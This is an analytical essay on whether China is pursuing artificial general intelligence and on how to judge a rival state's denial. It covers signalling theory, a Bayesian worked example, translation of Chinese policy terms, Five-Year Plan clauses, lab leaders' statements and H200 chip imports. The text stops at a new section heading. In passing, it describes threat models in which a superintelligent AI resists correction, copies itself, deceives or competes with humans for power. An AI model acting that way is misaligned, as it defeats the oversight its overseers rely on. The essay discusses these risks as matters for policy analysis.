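# Judging a rival state's claim not to seek dangerous AI, and who must stop a one-sided race

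## The claim, the race and how to weigh a denial

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence. American officials and the heads of American AI companies argue that their country must build the most powerful systems first, because China will otherwise do so. Many specialists on China answer that China is not trying to build them, or at least not yet. An American slowdown could give China the lead if China is in fact trying. But if the specialists are right, the United States is racing alone, and its usual reason for taking the risks of a race no longer holds.

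In September 2026, just after researchers at US laboratories warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity, President Donald Trump replied that he wanted to keep the lead over China "because whoever wins AI, wins", as the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported. In November he told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI in any form. He has repeatedly warned that such rules could hold the country back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The idea that the United States must win this race is older. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), find it in the title of the administration's AI Action Plan ("Winning the Race"), in a congressional commission's 2024 call for a government crash programme, and in the arguments of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei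 of Anthropic, who both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies winning the race.

Even the case for slowing down depends on a judgment about what China would do. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because unrestrained Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

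Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, took the contrary view in The Wire China in September 2025, arguing that American companies are racing each other and using China as the justification. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write more guardedly in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* disagrees. It describes a system in which the state builds the computing centres and funds the research while firms such as Alibaba turn breakthroughs into products, and concludes that anyone who thinks the Party indifferent to AGI has overlooked this system.

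### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest the gap might be as wide as the one between humans and fieldmice.

Recursive self-improvement might lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence. In this process, AI systems do part of the research that produces the next generation of AI. That generation is better at research, so it does more of the work, faster, and the cycle repeats with less and less human help. Chip design and manufacture may become part of the cycle too. Researchers call a rapid version of this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in coding agents' engineering work, though they cite sceptics who expect procurement and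 production to limit its effect on the economy.

Actors might race because the loop could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. The loop also gives people reason to fear a race, because a developer in a hurry has less time to find out whether a system pursues the intended goals, and a superintelligent system with other goals might not let anyone correct it.

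In a one-sided race, one state or its companies pursue AI that could escape human control while the rival does not. This differs from a race in which both sides are running and one is clearly ahead. It can also coexist with fierce competition over other things. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other axes of progress, and Froman, in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, suggests that China may be on "an entirely different course", by which he means putting AI into factories at scale. So "China is racing in AI" and "China is not racing to AGI" can both be true, and some of the disagreement seems to come from people who take one as a denial of the other. American policy doesn't fully fit an all-out race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

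### Four claims that pass for one

People who say China is not in the race may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

A government that says "We do not seek it" would be stating a policy that AGI or recursive self-improvement is not its goal. A stronger version would promise to avoid them. No formal statement of this kind by Beijing has been found in English, though Chinese-language ministry records could contain one.

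Beijing often says that it rejects rivalry over AI. When a reporter asked about the global AI race on 5 June 2026, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026). Anadolu (2026) reported the same answer from the ministry's transcript. President Xi Jinping said in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Mao's colleague Guo Jiakun complained in September of "malicious competition". Later that month Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, asked for joint "guardrails and brakes" instead of an arms race, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

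These remarks are about how countries should treat one another, not about what China is building. A government could make them sincerely and still fund AGI. There is also some reason to doubt their sincerity. The day before Guo spoke, a top Chinese official presented AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

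China can warn about losing control of AI without renouncing dangerous systems. Xi has said that AI should "always remain under human control", and China's internet regulator has since 2024 described a scenario in which AI copies itself and competes with humans for power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Altman and Amodei issue similar warnings while their companies build the systems they warn about.

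"We cannot build it yet" is a claim about ability, and the people making it are mostly engineers. Researchers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint that they trail the Americans by months or more. Froman quotes a shorter estimate by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, who put the gap at perhaps three to six months. Qian names advanced chips and memory as the binding constraint. Froman writes that China follows its own strategy "by choice or by necessity", which leaves open how long its restraint would last. Better chips would change little if China keeps to smaller models by choice, but if it does so by necessity, the restraint will end when the shortage does.

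"Analysts see no sign of it" describes what outsiders have found in the evidence they looked at. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project. They judged that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national target. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* gives much the same reading of the Politburo's April 2025 study session, which called for an "application-oriented approach". Findings like these go out of date quickly. The Wire China article predates the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, and by November 2026 jacquesthibs (2026) was reporting in *Trump on superintelligence* that heads of Chinese laboratories talk openly about recursive self-improvement.

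The claim that China is not interested in AGI comes largely from people other than Chinese officials. Beijing has rejected the idea of a race, and foreign scholars have inferred that it is not running one. An American official who says "China claims not to want AGI" and a critic who says "China has told us it isn't racing" both attribute to Beijing more than it has said.

### Why the claim resists testing

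If Beijing did make the claim, it would be a negative, so no number of empty buildings could prove it, though one good counterexample would refute it. A secret AGI programme would also look much like a permitted one, because the same chips in the same data centres can train a system for factory scheduling or one for AI research. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

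The claim would also concern intention, which can change without any visible sign. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, think the American story of a race could push China into one. This is a form of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety alarm the other. A sincere denial might therefore become false within months.

It is also hard to say what China would be denying, because definitions of general AI differ. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* defines it as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills. Froman's definition adds that the system improves itself and surpasses human beings, which is a much higher bar. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found that a Beijing policy on promoting AI under that term hardly differed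 from discussions of ordinary AI. Whether the term appears in a Chinese document is therefore weaker evidence of China's aims than an English translation suggests.

American usage has become no clearer. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define it, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Three days earlier, China's foreign ministry had said that it "attaches importance" to the new term, which does not amount to adopting it, as CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported. Under Washington's official usage, a Chinese promise never to build super intelligence would now cover all of China's AI, including ordinary chatbots.

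Finally, a government can speak only for itself. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, says he wants to establish a long-term organisation in China dedicated to AGI, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Leads Tencent's AGI Push As China Expands AI Ambitions*. How much this tells us about the state depends on how far the state steers its companies, and the Jamestown Foundation and The Wire China disagree about that. The answer may hardly matter to anyone worried about losing control of AI, because an honest government denial would be no use to them if Tencent had built the system on its own initiative.

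### Signals, indices and costs

Scholars of international politics studied the credibility of such statements long before AI. Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), divided the evidence that states read in one another's behaviour into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning is set by convention, so a deceiver can send it as easily as an honest government can. An index is a statement or act that observers believe is tied so closely to a state's real capabilities or intentions that the state could hardly fake it.

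Mao Ning's answer at the press briefing was a signal, while a data centre's power use is closer to an index, since nobody can train a large model without electricity. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an American project track the second kind of evidence: grid data on data centres, the volume of chip smuggling, and lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers.

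Indices can mislead in two ways. Jervis stressed that a deceiver who learns which indices an observer trusts can try to fake them. An index can also be genuine but consistent with both an honest denial and a false one. I suspect there are too few known cases of deception in this field to say which problem is more common, but the second is easy to find. Froman reports that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 34,000. The figures show that China is serious about putting machines to work, but it would have bought the same robots if it had a secret AGI programme. Qian makes the corresponding point against the alarmists. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power does not make up for missing chips.

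James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that governments have private information about their plans and often have reasons to misrepresent it, so a statement that costs nothing to make (cheap talk) may persuade nobody. A costly signal is an act that would be much more costly for a state hiding a programme than for an honest one. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways to send one. A government can take a loss now that it cannot recover (sinking costs), or arrange to suffer one later if it breaks its word (tying its hands).

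A gesture makes a state's denial more persuasive if a dishonest state would lose more by making it than an honest one would. If Beijing spent a billion dollars on an AI safety institute, the money would be gone whether or not a secret programme existed, so an observer would learn little about whether there was one. Opening laboratories to foreign inspectors would be more persuasive, because a state with something to hide risks far more by it.

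A verbal denial fails this test because China has reason to make one whether or not it is racing for AGI. At the July conference Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Mint took as a jab at the American ban on exporting the best chips to China. Even with no interest in AGI, China would want that ban lifted and would gain from seeming harmless, and if it were racing it would need the chips even more. American companies have incentives too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage saying that many who promote the race story stand to profit from it through investment and lighter regulation. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they mean neither side's word is strong evidence.

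### Putting numbers on a denial

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how little a rival state's denial can lower the probability that it is seeking dangerous AI. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

An observer starts by thinking it 30% likely that a state is secretly racing. The state then denies it. The observer reckons that a racing state would issue such a denial 90% of the time and an innocent one 95% of the time. The new estimate is the share of all the denials one would expect that come from racing states:

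(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.27 / 0.935 ≈ 0.29

The denial has moved the estimate by about one percentage point, because the state would be almost equally likely to issue it whether or not it was seeking dangerous AI. The observer can reach this result without thinking the state dishonest.

Now the state opens its sites to inspectors. Suppose that a racing state would do this 10% of the time, perhaps because it trusts itself to hide the important building, and that an innocent state would do it 50% of the time, since innocent states have military and commercial secrets too. Then:

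(0.289 × 0.10) / (0.289 × 0.10 + 0.711 × 0.50) ≈ 0.075

The estimate falls to about 7.5%. On the same assumptions, a refusal would raise the estimate to about 42%, even though half of all innocent states would also refuse.

The starting probability strongly affects the result. Here is the same sequence for a second observer, who accepts every likelihood above but starts at 70%.

| | Observer who starts at 30% | Observer who starts at 70% |
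|---|---|---|
| After the denial | 29% | 69% |
| After the denial, if the state then opens its sites | 7.5% | 31% |
| After the denial, if the state refuses to open them | 42% | 80% |

Two reasonable people can therefore watch the same inspection and disagree about whether to slow down. Past errors should inform the starting estimate, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites evidence that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese AI progress. That is a reason to lower the starting estimate slightly, though overestimating a country's progress is not quite the same mistake as overestimating its ambition.

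Repeating a denial adds little if the repetitions aren't independent. An observer using the formula can multiply in a new piece of evidence only if it adds information to what came before, so ten spokespeople working from one script count as roughly one denial. The same formula applies to the claim that analysts see no sign of a programme, and the result depends on how likely they are to detect one. Assuming they never raise a false alarm, analysts who would notice a hidden programme four times in five lower an estimate of 30% to about 8% when they report nothing. If they would notice it one time in ten, the estimate falls only to about 28%.

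### Assessment and verification

Everything that outsiders now believe about China's aims comes from assessment, which means judging what a rival is doing from outside and without its cooperation, for example by reading Party journals or counting smuggled chips. Verification means checking a declared fact or promise by agreed means, such as inspection or monitoring. Assessment can start immediately and cover anything, but the rival may be hiding the evidence. Verification gives outsiders access they couldn't otherwise get, but it covers only what the parties have agreed to check.

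Verification also needs a written text. When Trump and Xi met in November 2026, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentions this, so inspectors would have no wording to hold either army to. There is even less to check on AGI, because Beijing has declared nothing about its programmes and promised no limits on them. Until it does, inspectors would have nothing to verify, however much access China gave them.

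## What Chinese official texts and laboratory leaders say

China has made no declaration for outsiders to check, so they work from what Beijing and its companies write for other purposes. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which appeared in March 2026 and sets the Chinese state's priorities up to 2030, has one clause on general AI. According to EUCLERA's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the state will encourage work on AI agents, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and similar technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

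A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, translates the Chinese clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径 as "actively" exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". The original clause has no word for "actively", so the translation makes the government sound slightly keener than the Chinese does. The author complains that the drafters gave the subject less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and suspects they don't understand what it means.

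The plan uses stronger language for other technologies. It calls for "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and machine tools, and sets a figure of about 110 gigawatts for nuclear power. The sentence on general AI calls for exploration and gives no date, budget or responsible body. In the plan's box of frontier research projects, the AI entry covers chips, software, model infrastructure and algorithms but leaves out general AI. The brain science entry is bolder, since it commits the state to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system".

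Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, says in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that it is also missing from the government's annual work report for 2026. She infers that Beijing regards AGI as a goal for later, worth researchers' time but not worth staking the future on.

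### One term, two translations

Much depends on how one translates 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The ambiguity lies in 通用 ("general"), since 人工智能 simply means artificial intelligence. *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), credits the term to Pei Wang, a colleague of Ben Goertzel, who popularised the English "AGI" in the early 2000s. Wang used the Chinese term for the same concept. The CSET team, which has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents, thinks Western readers should not dwell on the distinction.

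But Chinese writers have since used Wang's term for things that already exist. In June 2024 China Electronics News (2024) published an article saying that AI had already entered a stage of 通用人工智能 "represented by large models". CCID (2025), a state research institute for the electronics industry, surveyed the 通用人工智能 industry and gave figures for the market in large language models. It can't have meant human-level AI, because none was on sale in April 2025. Academics often do mean human-level AI. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence*, translate the term as "Artificial general intelligence, AGI" and write about its future prospects. CSET's translations have varied too, and *China's Cognitive AI Research* uses "General Purpose AI".

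The choice matters a good deal for the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017. The State Council, China's cabinet, included "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" in its account of new-generation AI, as Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation translates it. If the term means AGI, China declared its interest in 2017. The CSET study of cognitive AI comes close to this reading by describing general AI as the plan's key to dominating the field. If the term means general-purpose AI, the State Council was asking for mathematics that would work on more than one kind of task, which was an ordinary research aim at the time. Johnson is inconsistent about the term, since he quotes the characters from the 2017 plan but later writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" them.

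Qian accepts the modest translation for 2017 but rejects it for 2026. In the new plan, the sentence after the AGI clause promotes general-purpose large models (通用大模型) alongside industry-specific ones, so she argues that the drafters treated those models and 通用人工智能 as separate tracks. This is a good argument against the usage in China Electronics News, because there is no need to explore a path to something that already exists. It is less decisive against Costigan, who still reads the 2026 term as "general-purpose" AI and thinks "general" describes the tool's uses, not any likeness to human intelligence. In the same forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society translates the term as artificial general intelligence.

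Still, the two translations differ less in 2026 than they did in 2017. Even on Costigan's reading, Beijing is seeking a kind of AI that is more general than today's large models and that nobody has yet built, which many people would call AGI. It is unclear from the clause whether the drafters expect it to match humans, let alone surpass them.

### The stress on deployment

Far more of the official writing is about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through science, industry, public services and daily life. *PLA Daily translation* reports adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and describes AI Plus as industrial policy that puts diffusion first. Under the Five-Year Plan, which continues AI Plus, officials are to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

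Local governments have to turn such documents into their own plans, which show what local officials think the central government wants. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government, in south-west China, issued its *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) on 31 July 2026. Its goals for 2030 include a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan and an adoption rate above 90% for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. The city also wants major breakthroughs in core technologies, but its numerical goals concern business and use.

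Qian summarises the case for deployment made by two well-known figures. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI development strategy, holds that getting AI to everyone matters more to China than chasing the grand narrative of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasts China's use of AI on practical development problems with an American pursuit of AGI that he thinks is meant to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. Neither man speaks for the government, and Ren's company sells cloud and AI services to customers who want practical results. Their remarks are evidence of a widespread view among people the government is likely to listen to. But they describe priorities, and a country with a large research budget can also pursue its second priority.

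Some official writing supports both views. *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (January 2026), from CAICT, a state institute for information technology, describes AI in its foreword as moving from "having ability" to "being useful". The foreword also reports a technical leap in which models improve themselves by interacting with the real world.

### Founders, scientists and the Politburo

Chinese officials discuss AGI more cautiously in public than Americans do, according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, which draws on experience of expert dialogues between the two sides. Chinese company founders are less cautious. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said publicly that he wants to create AGI, and Qian reports that in 2025 he said his laboratory was betting on three routes: mathematics and coding, natural language, and multimodality (models that handle images and sound as well as text). Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive,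 called AGI "a certainty" in September 2025 and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bloomberg report that Wu had made AGI the company's primary objective.

Z.ai has the same stated goal. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes building a brain that understands the physical world, giving it hands and feet, and feeding the results of its actions back into the model so that it can learn and try again. His co-founder Tang Jie went further in July 2026, telling staff that the company would concentrate on self-improving AI for two years, according to Mint (2026).

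Some of this may be salesmanship. Zhang gave his interview just before Z.ai went public, and a grand goal helps to sell shares. Qian grants this, but she finds much the same design in the writings of founders, academics and scientists close to the state, and concludes that it is more than coordinated messaging. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if they are all responding to the same circumstances. China is short of advanced chips and has plenty of factories, so a theory in which AI learns from robots suits everyone there, as Qian herself says.

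The scientists do have the state's support. Zhu Songchun, a specialist in computer vision, returned from the United States in September 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, with backing from the city government and the science ministry. According to the World Robot Conference's *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), Zhu set up special AGI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021 and became director of a national key laboratory for AGI in 2023. The education ministry supported a joint training programme that began the same year. In 2024 his institute presented an artificial little girl called Tong Tong as the world's first "general intelligent person", and the city government included her in its annual work report.

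Johnson reports that the institute's task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human being, so its name must refer to AGI, despite the translation problem. The Chinese state has funded the institute since 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it has no interest in AGI. However, a programme that teaches an artificial child is quite different from a crash effort to build superintelligence.

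Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, presented similar ideas to the Party's top leaders in April 2025, when he briefed a Politburo study session on AI chaired by Xi Jinping. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, define the aim of AI as making machines think and act like humans. They write that one of the main ways to achieve this is to build machines that learn by acting in the world, and they advise on how China can lead a global race for embodied intelligence. Three months after the briefing, Zheng spoke at China's main AI conference about systems that would take a high-level objective, break it into tasks and use the results to refine their own behaviour.

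The Politburo therefore heard from a man who wants human-like AI, but it is harder to tell whether its members agreed with him. AEI read the session as stressing applications, based on one of Xi's instructions. Johnson read it the opposite way, based on another instruction, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Xi asked for both basic research and practical use, as he would have for almost any other technology.

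### What Beijing writes about losing control

The internet regulator's scenario of AI competing with people for power comes from its AI Safety Governance Framework. In the 2025 edition, the scenario begins with "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", after which AI might acquire outside resources and develop self-awareness. The regulator's 2026 update, published in mid-September, focuses more on the present. According to Mint, it describes AI as increasingly able to carry out tasks for people, interact with the physical world and deceive. Xi's demand in July that AI stay under human control is consistent with these concerns.

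The warnings have not made Beijing more eager to slow down. On the day the regulator published its update, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow AI down as "fearmongering" and a Cold War tactic. He may have been objecting to the proposed chip controls as much as the slowdown, since Amodei had just called for both in one essay.

An article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, suggests how these two positions fit together. Writing in state media the day before the update, Chen called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and saw threats to Party rule, infrastructure, data security and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploited the technology. Someone who fears an adversary's AI has a reason to want better AI himself. CSET found that the Chinese government also sponsors research on giving AI "values", so that advanced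 systems will learn on their own in ways that suit the people and the state. Both the article and this research point towards controlling powerful AI rather than abstaining from it. Tang Jie likewise promised billions of dollars for "extreme safety governance" along with his self-improvement project.

### How Western readers have used the texts

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the commission's report offered no evidence of this. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely counts 793 pages and 344 endnotes but only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages that recommend an American race.

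Lovely also looked at the 2017 plan, which is often cited as evidence of Chinese ambition. The plan aimed for world leadership by 2030 and set a target of one trillion yuan for the AI industry, which he converted to about $190 billion at 2024 prices. He compared this with a market forecast of $155 billion for China and concluded that the planners had ordinary industrial growth in mind. He argued that anyone who says China is rushing to build AGI should justify the claim, but he did not rule out that it is.

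Lovely ends his article by reprinting a comment by the writer Gwern about Steve Hsu, whom Gwern calls a long-time China hawk. Hsu talked to investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024 and reported no Manhattan Project and little interest in a race. The people he met were confident that if the Americans built something important, China could copy it within a few years. Hsu's evidence counts for more because he had been inclined to expect the opposite. But it predates DeepSeek's breakthrough of early 2025, and the attitude he describes is a plan to start racing once somebody else has shown that the goal can be reached.

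Ó hÉigeartaigh argued against the race story in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" in June 2025, three months before his article with Loke. He found little evidence of an AGI effort directed from the top in China, but acknowledged that he could not see into the country's defence sector, as *PLA Daily translation* notes. This gap is serious because a secret programme might well be military. In February 2026, a month before the Five-Year Plan came out, Kyle Chan of RAND reached similar conclusions in "Does China Care About AGI?", partly because Chinese policy documents rarely referred to AGI.

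Qian objects to the method behind such findings because she thinks the appearance of "AGI" or "recursive self-improvement" in a policy document or a chief executive's speech is a poor measure of how hard China is pushing at the frontier. Chinese laboratories automate their coding because it is useful, and they don't need a theory of AGI to do so. State-backed laboratories, she writes, are "creatively interpreting" AI Plus to justify research aimed at AGI. Searching for the term will miss that work and wrongly count documents in which 通用人工智能 means an ordinary chatbot. Because this method both undercounts and overcounts, a longer list of documents won't fix it.

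Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute found 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. AI clearly matters much more to Beijing than it did then, but the count doesn't separate mentions of factory software from mentions of systems that do their own research.

### The case that AGI is already state policy

Johnson and the CSET researchers give the strongest opposing reading, denying that deployment and AGI are alternatives. Johnson describes them as two pillars of one strategy, in which practical uses bring growth and political legitimacy while frontier research opens the way to AGI under Chinese control. CSET adds a scientific reason. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide move towards embodied AI as a critical pathway to AGI, at a time when many Western scientists were betting on language models. *Wuhan's AI Development*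 (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) likewise finds top state-funded institutes exploring alternatives to large models. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Wuhan pilot would bring AI into all the city's industry and commerce, then spread through Hubei province and finally cover the country.

If this is right, the main evidence that China is not interested in AGI is much weaker. A factory robot would do productive work and also generate training data for AGI, so the AI Plus targets would be part of the pursuit of AGI. Observers waiting for a Chinese Manhattan Project, with one enormous data centre and a secret budget, would be wrongly expecting China to pursue AGI the way an American programme would.

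But an ordinary drive for productivity would explain the robots just as well. Qian thinks the state probably supports embodied AI because of the low birth rate and the shrinking workforce. And if every deployment counts as work towards AGI, no Chinese AI policy could count as evidence that China isn't pursuing it. Hannas told The Washington Times that nobody knows exactly what China spends on this research, so spending figures can't yet settle the matter.

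Some of Johnson's documents are also weaker evidence than he suggests. He writes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark in the AI Plus policy, but the Chinese phrases he quotes from it concern agents, smart devices and scientific models, and none contains 通用人工智能. His evidence from the industry ministry in June 2025 is about general-purpose large models, which the 2026 plan lists separately. He also cites 2023 competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui for *applications* of 通用人工智能, where the term almost certainly referred to existing technology, since companies were entering applications of it.

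Other documents are better evidence of China's interest in AGI. The city of Beijing's measures of May 2023 called for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through embodied and brain-inspired systems, and a Shanghai notice of April 2025 listed both among the subfields of its AGI programme. Together with Zhu's institute and the Five-Year Plan, these documents refute the claim that China has no interest in AGI and show that the state funds several lines of research towards it. They do not show that it has ordered a race, set a deadline or decided to accept the risks of getting there first.

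### How much weight a text can bear

A Five-Year Plan deserves more weight than an answer at a press briefing because the leadership writes it for its own officials. One contributor to the discussion of *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argues that such plans usually influence the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, and so commit resources in a way the 2017 document did not. If so, false priorities would lead provinces to spend money on the wrong things. The clause on general AI is therefore fairly good evidence that Beijing wants the research done.

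Silence about AGI is much weaker evidence, because a government can leave a programme out of a public plan and brief the few people who need to know without losing anything. Since the executive summary does not mention AGI, we can conclude that it was not a headline goal for Chinese officials in March 2026, but we can conclude very little about the army.

Later documents could be more informative. A switch from "explore" to the language the drafters used for chips would be a sign of an open national effort, as would an entry in the annual work report or the naming of a ministry to lead the work. But a leadership that wanted to race quietly would avoid all three, and a company could build self-improving AI without waiting for any of them.

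## What spending, chips and laboratory work show

A government that wanted self-improving AI would have to obtain chips, pay researchers and find electricity, whatever it said in its plans and speeches. A government that only wanted better chatbots and factory robots would have to do the same, so the useful evidence is conduct that ordinary commercial ambitions would not explain.

### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

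The best test so far involves Nvidia's H200, an American AI chip. It is no longer Nvidia's newest, but Chinese chips don't yet match it for training large models. Washington used to bar its sale to China. In December 2025 Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy it, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions that followed in January, including a cap on shipments at half the number sold to American customers and testing by a third party in the United States. Washington then approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

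Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. In July, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, had described deliveries as a "very small quantity". In August, ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

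Figures from November show strong demand for Nvidia's H200 chips among Chinese companies. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Even if all ten approved companies had received 10,000 each, deliveries would have been only a sixth of that stockpile. On the unofficial market in mainland China, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by the end of October, roughly three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

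Chinese companies want the American chips, but their government restricts purchases. CNA attributes this to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on American technology, while Brookings attributes it to a wish to favour Chinese chipmakers. Beijing's terms fit both explanations. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prefer Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model for its users). This reserves the American chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst. Such terms might come from a government that cares about frontier models or from one that mainly wants to guarantee its own chipmakers some customers.

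The 600,000 good chips left in storage are fairly strong evidence against a Chinese crash programme with a near deadline, because a state that expected the race to be over within two years would find it hard to leave them there. They are much weaker evidence against a long race, because a state that expected to be competing in 2035 would want chips that Washington could not cut off. They also can't rule out a smaller secret project, since some chips reach the mainland through intermediaries in numbers that nobody has published.

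Counts of chips on the mainland also leave out some of the computing power that Chinese companies control. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Low imports may also soon be weaker evidence of what Beijing wants. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to Chinese customers in the previous quarter, and Financial Express reports no public explanation for the halt.

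### Money and computing power

American companies plan to spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Brookings counts $650 billion in AI spending announced for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and Tom's Hardware later put the four companies' planned capital spending at about $725 billion. Most of the Chinese figures are for single companies. Z.ai, for instance, said in September that it would spend about $3 billion of a $5 billion fundraising on its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

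Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from before the H200 decision, estimated that the United States had ten times China's computing power, which it equated with a lead of one to two years. The post argues that the Chinese "don't really believe in recursive self-improvement", because nobody who did would calmly accept being two years behind. It describes China as a "fast follower" that plans to catch up on chips in about ten years and, in the meantime, to win by putting slightly weaker AI into robots, drones and factories.

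This argument holds only if China had a choice. Export controls and smaller budgets left Chinese companies unable to match American computing power, so their acceptance of the gap in 2025 reveals little about their beliefs. The post's account of Chinese strategy also comes mostly from personal conversations, as its author says in a footnote. But the argument has since become stronger for the Chinese state, because in 2026 Beijing had a way to narrow the gap and mostly declined to use it.

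### A laboratory in Shanghai

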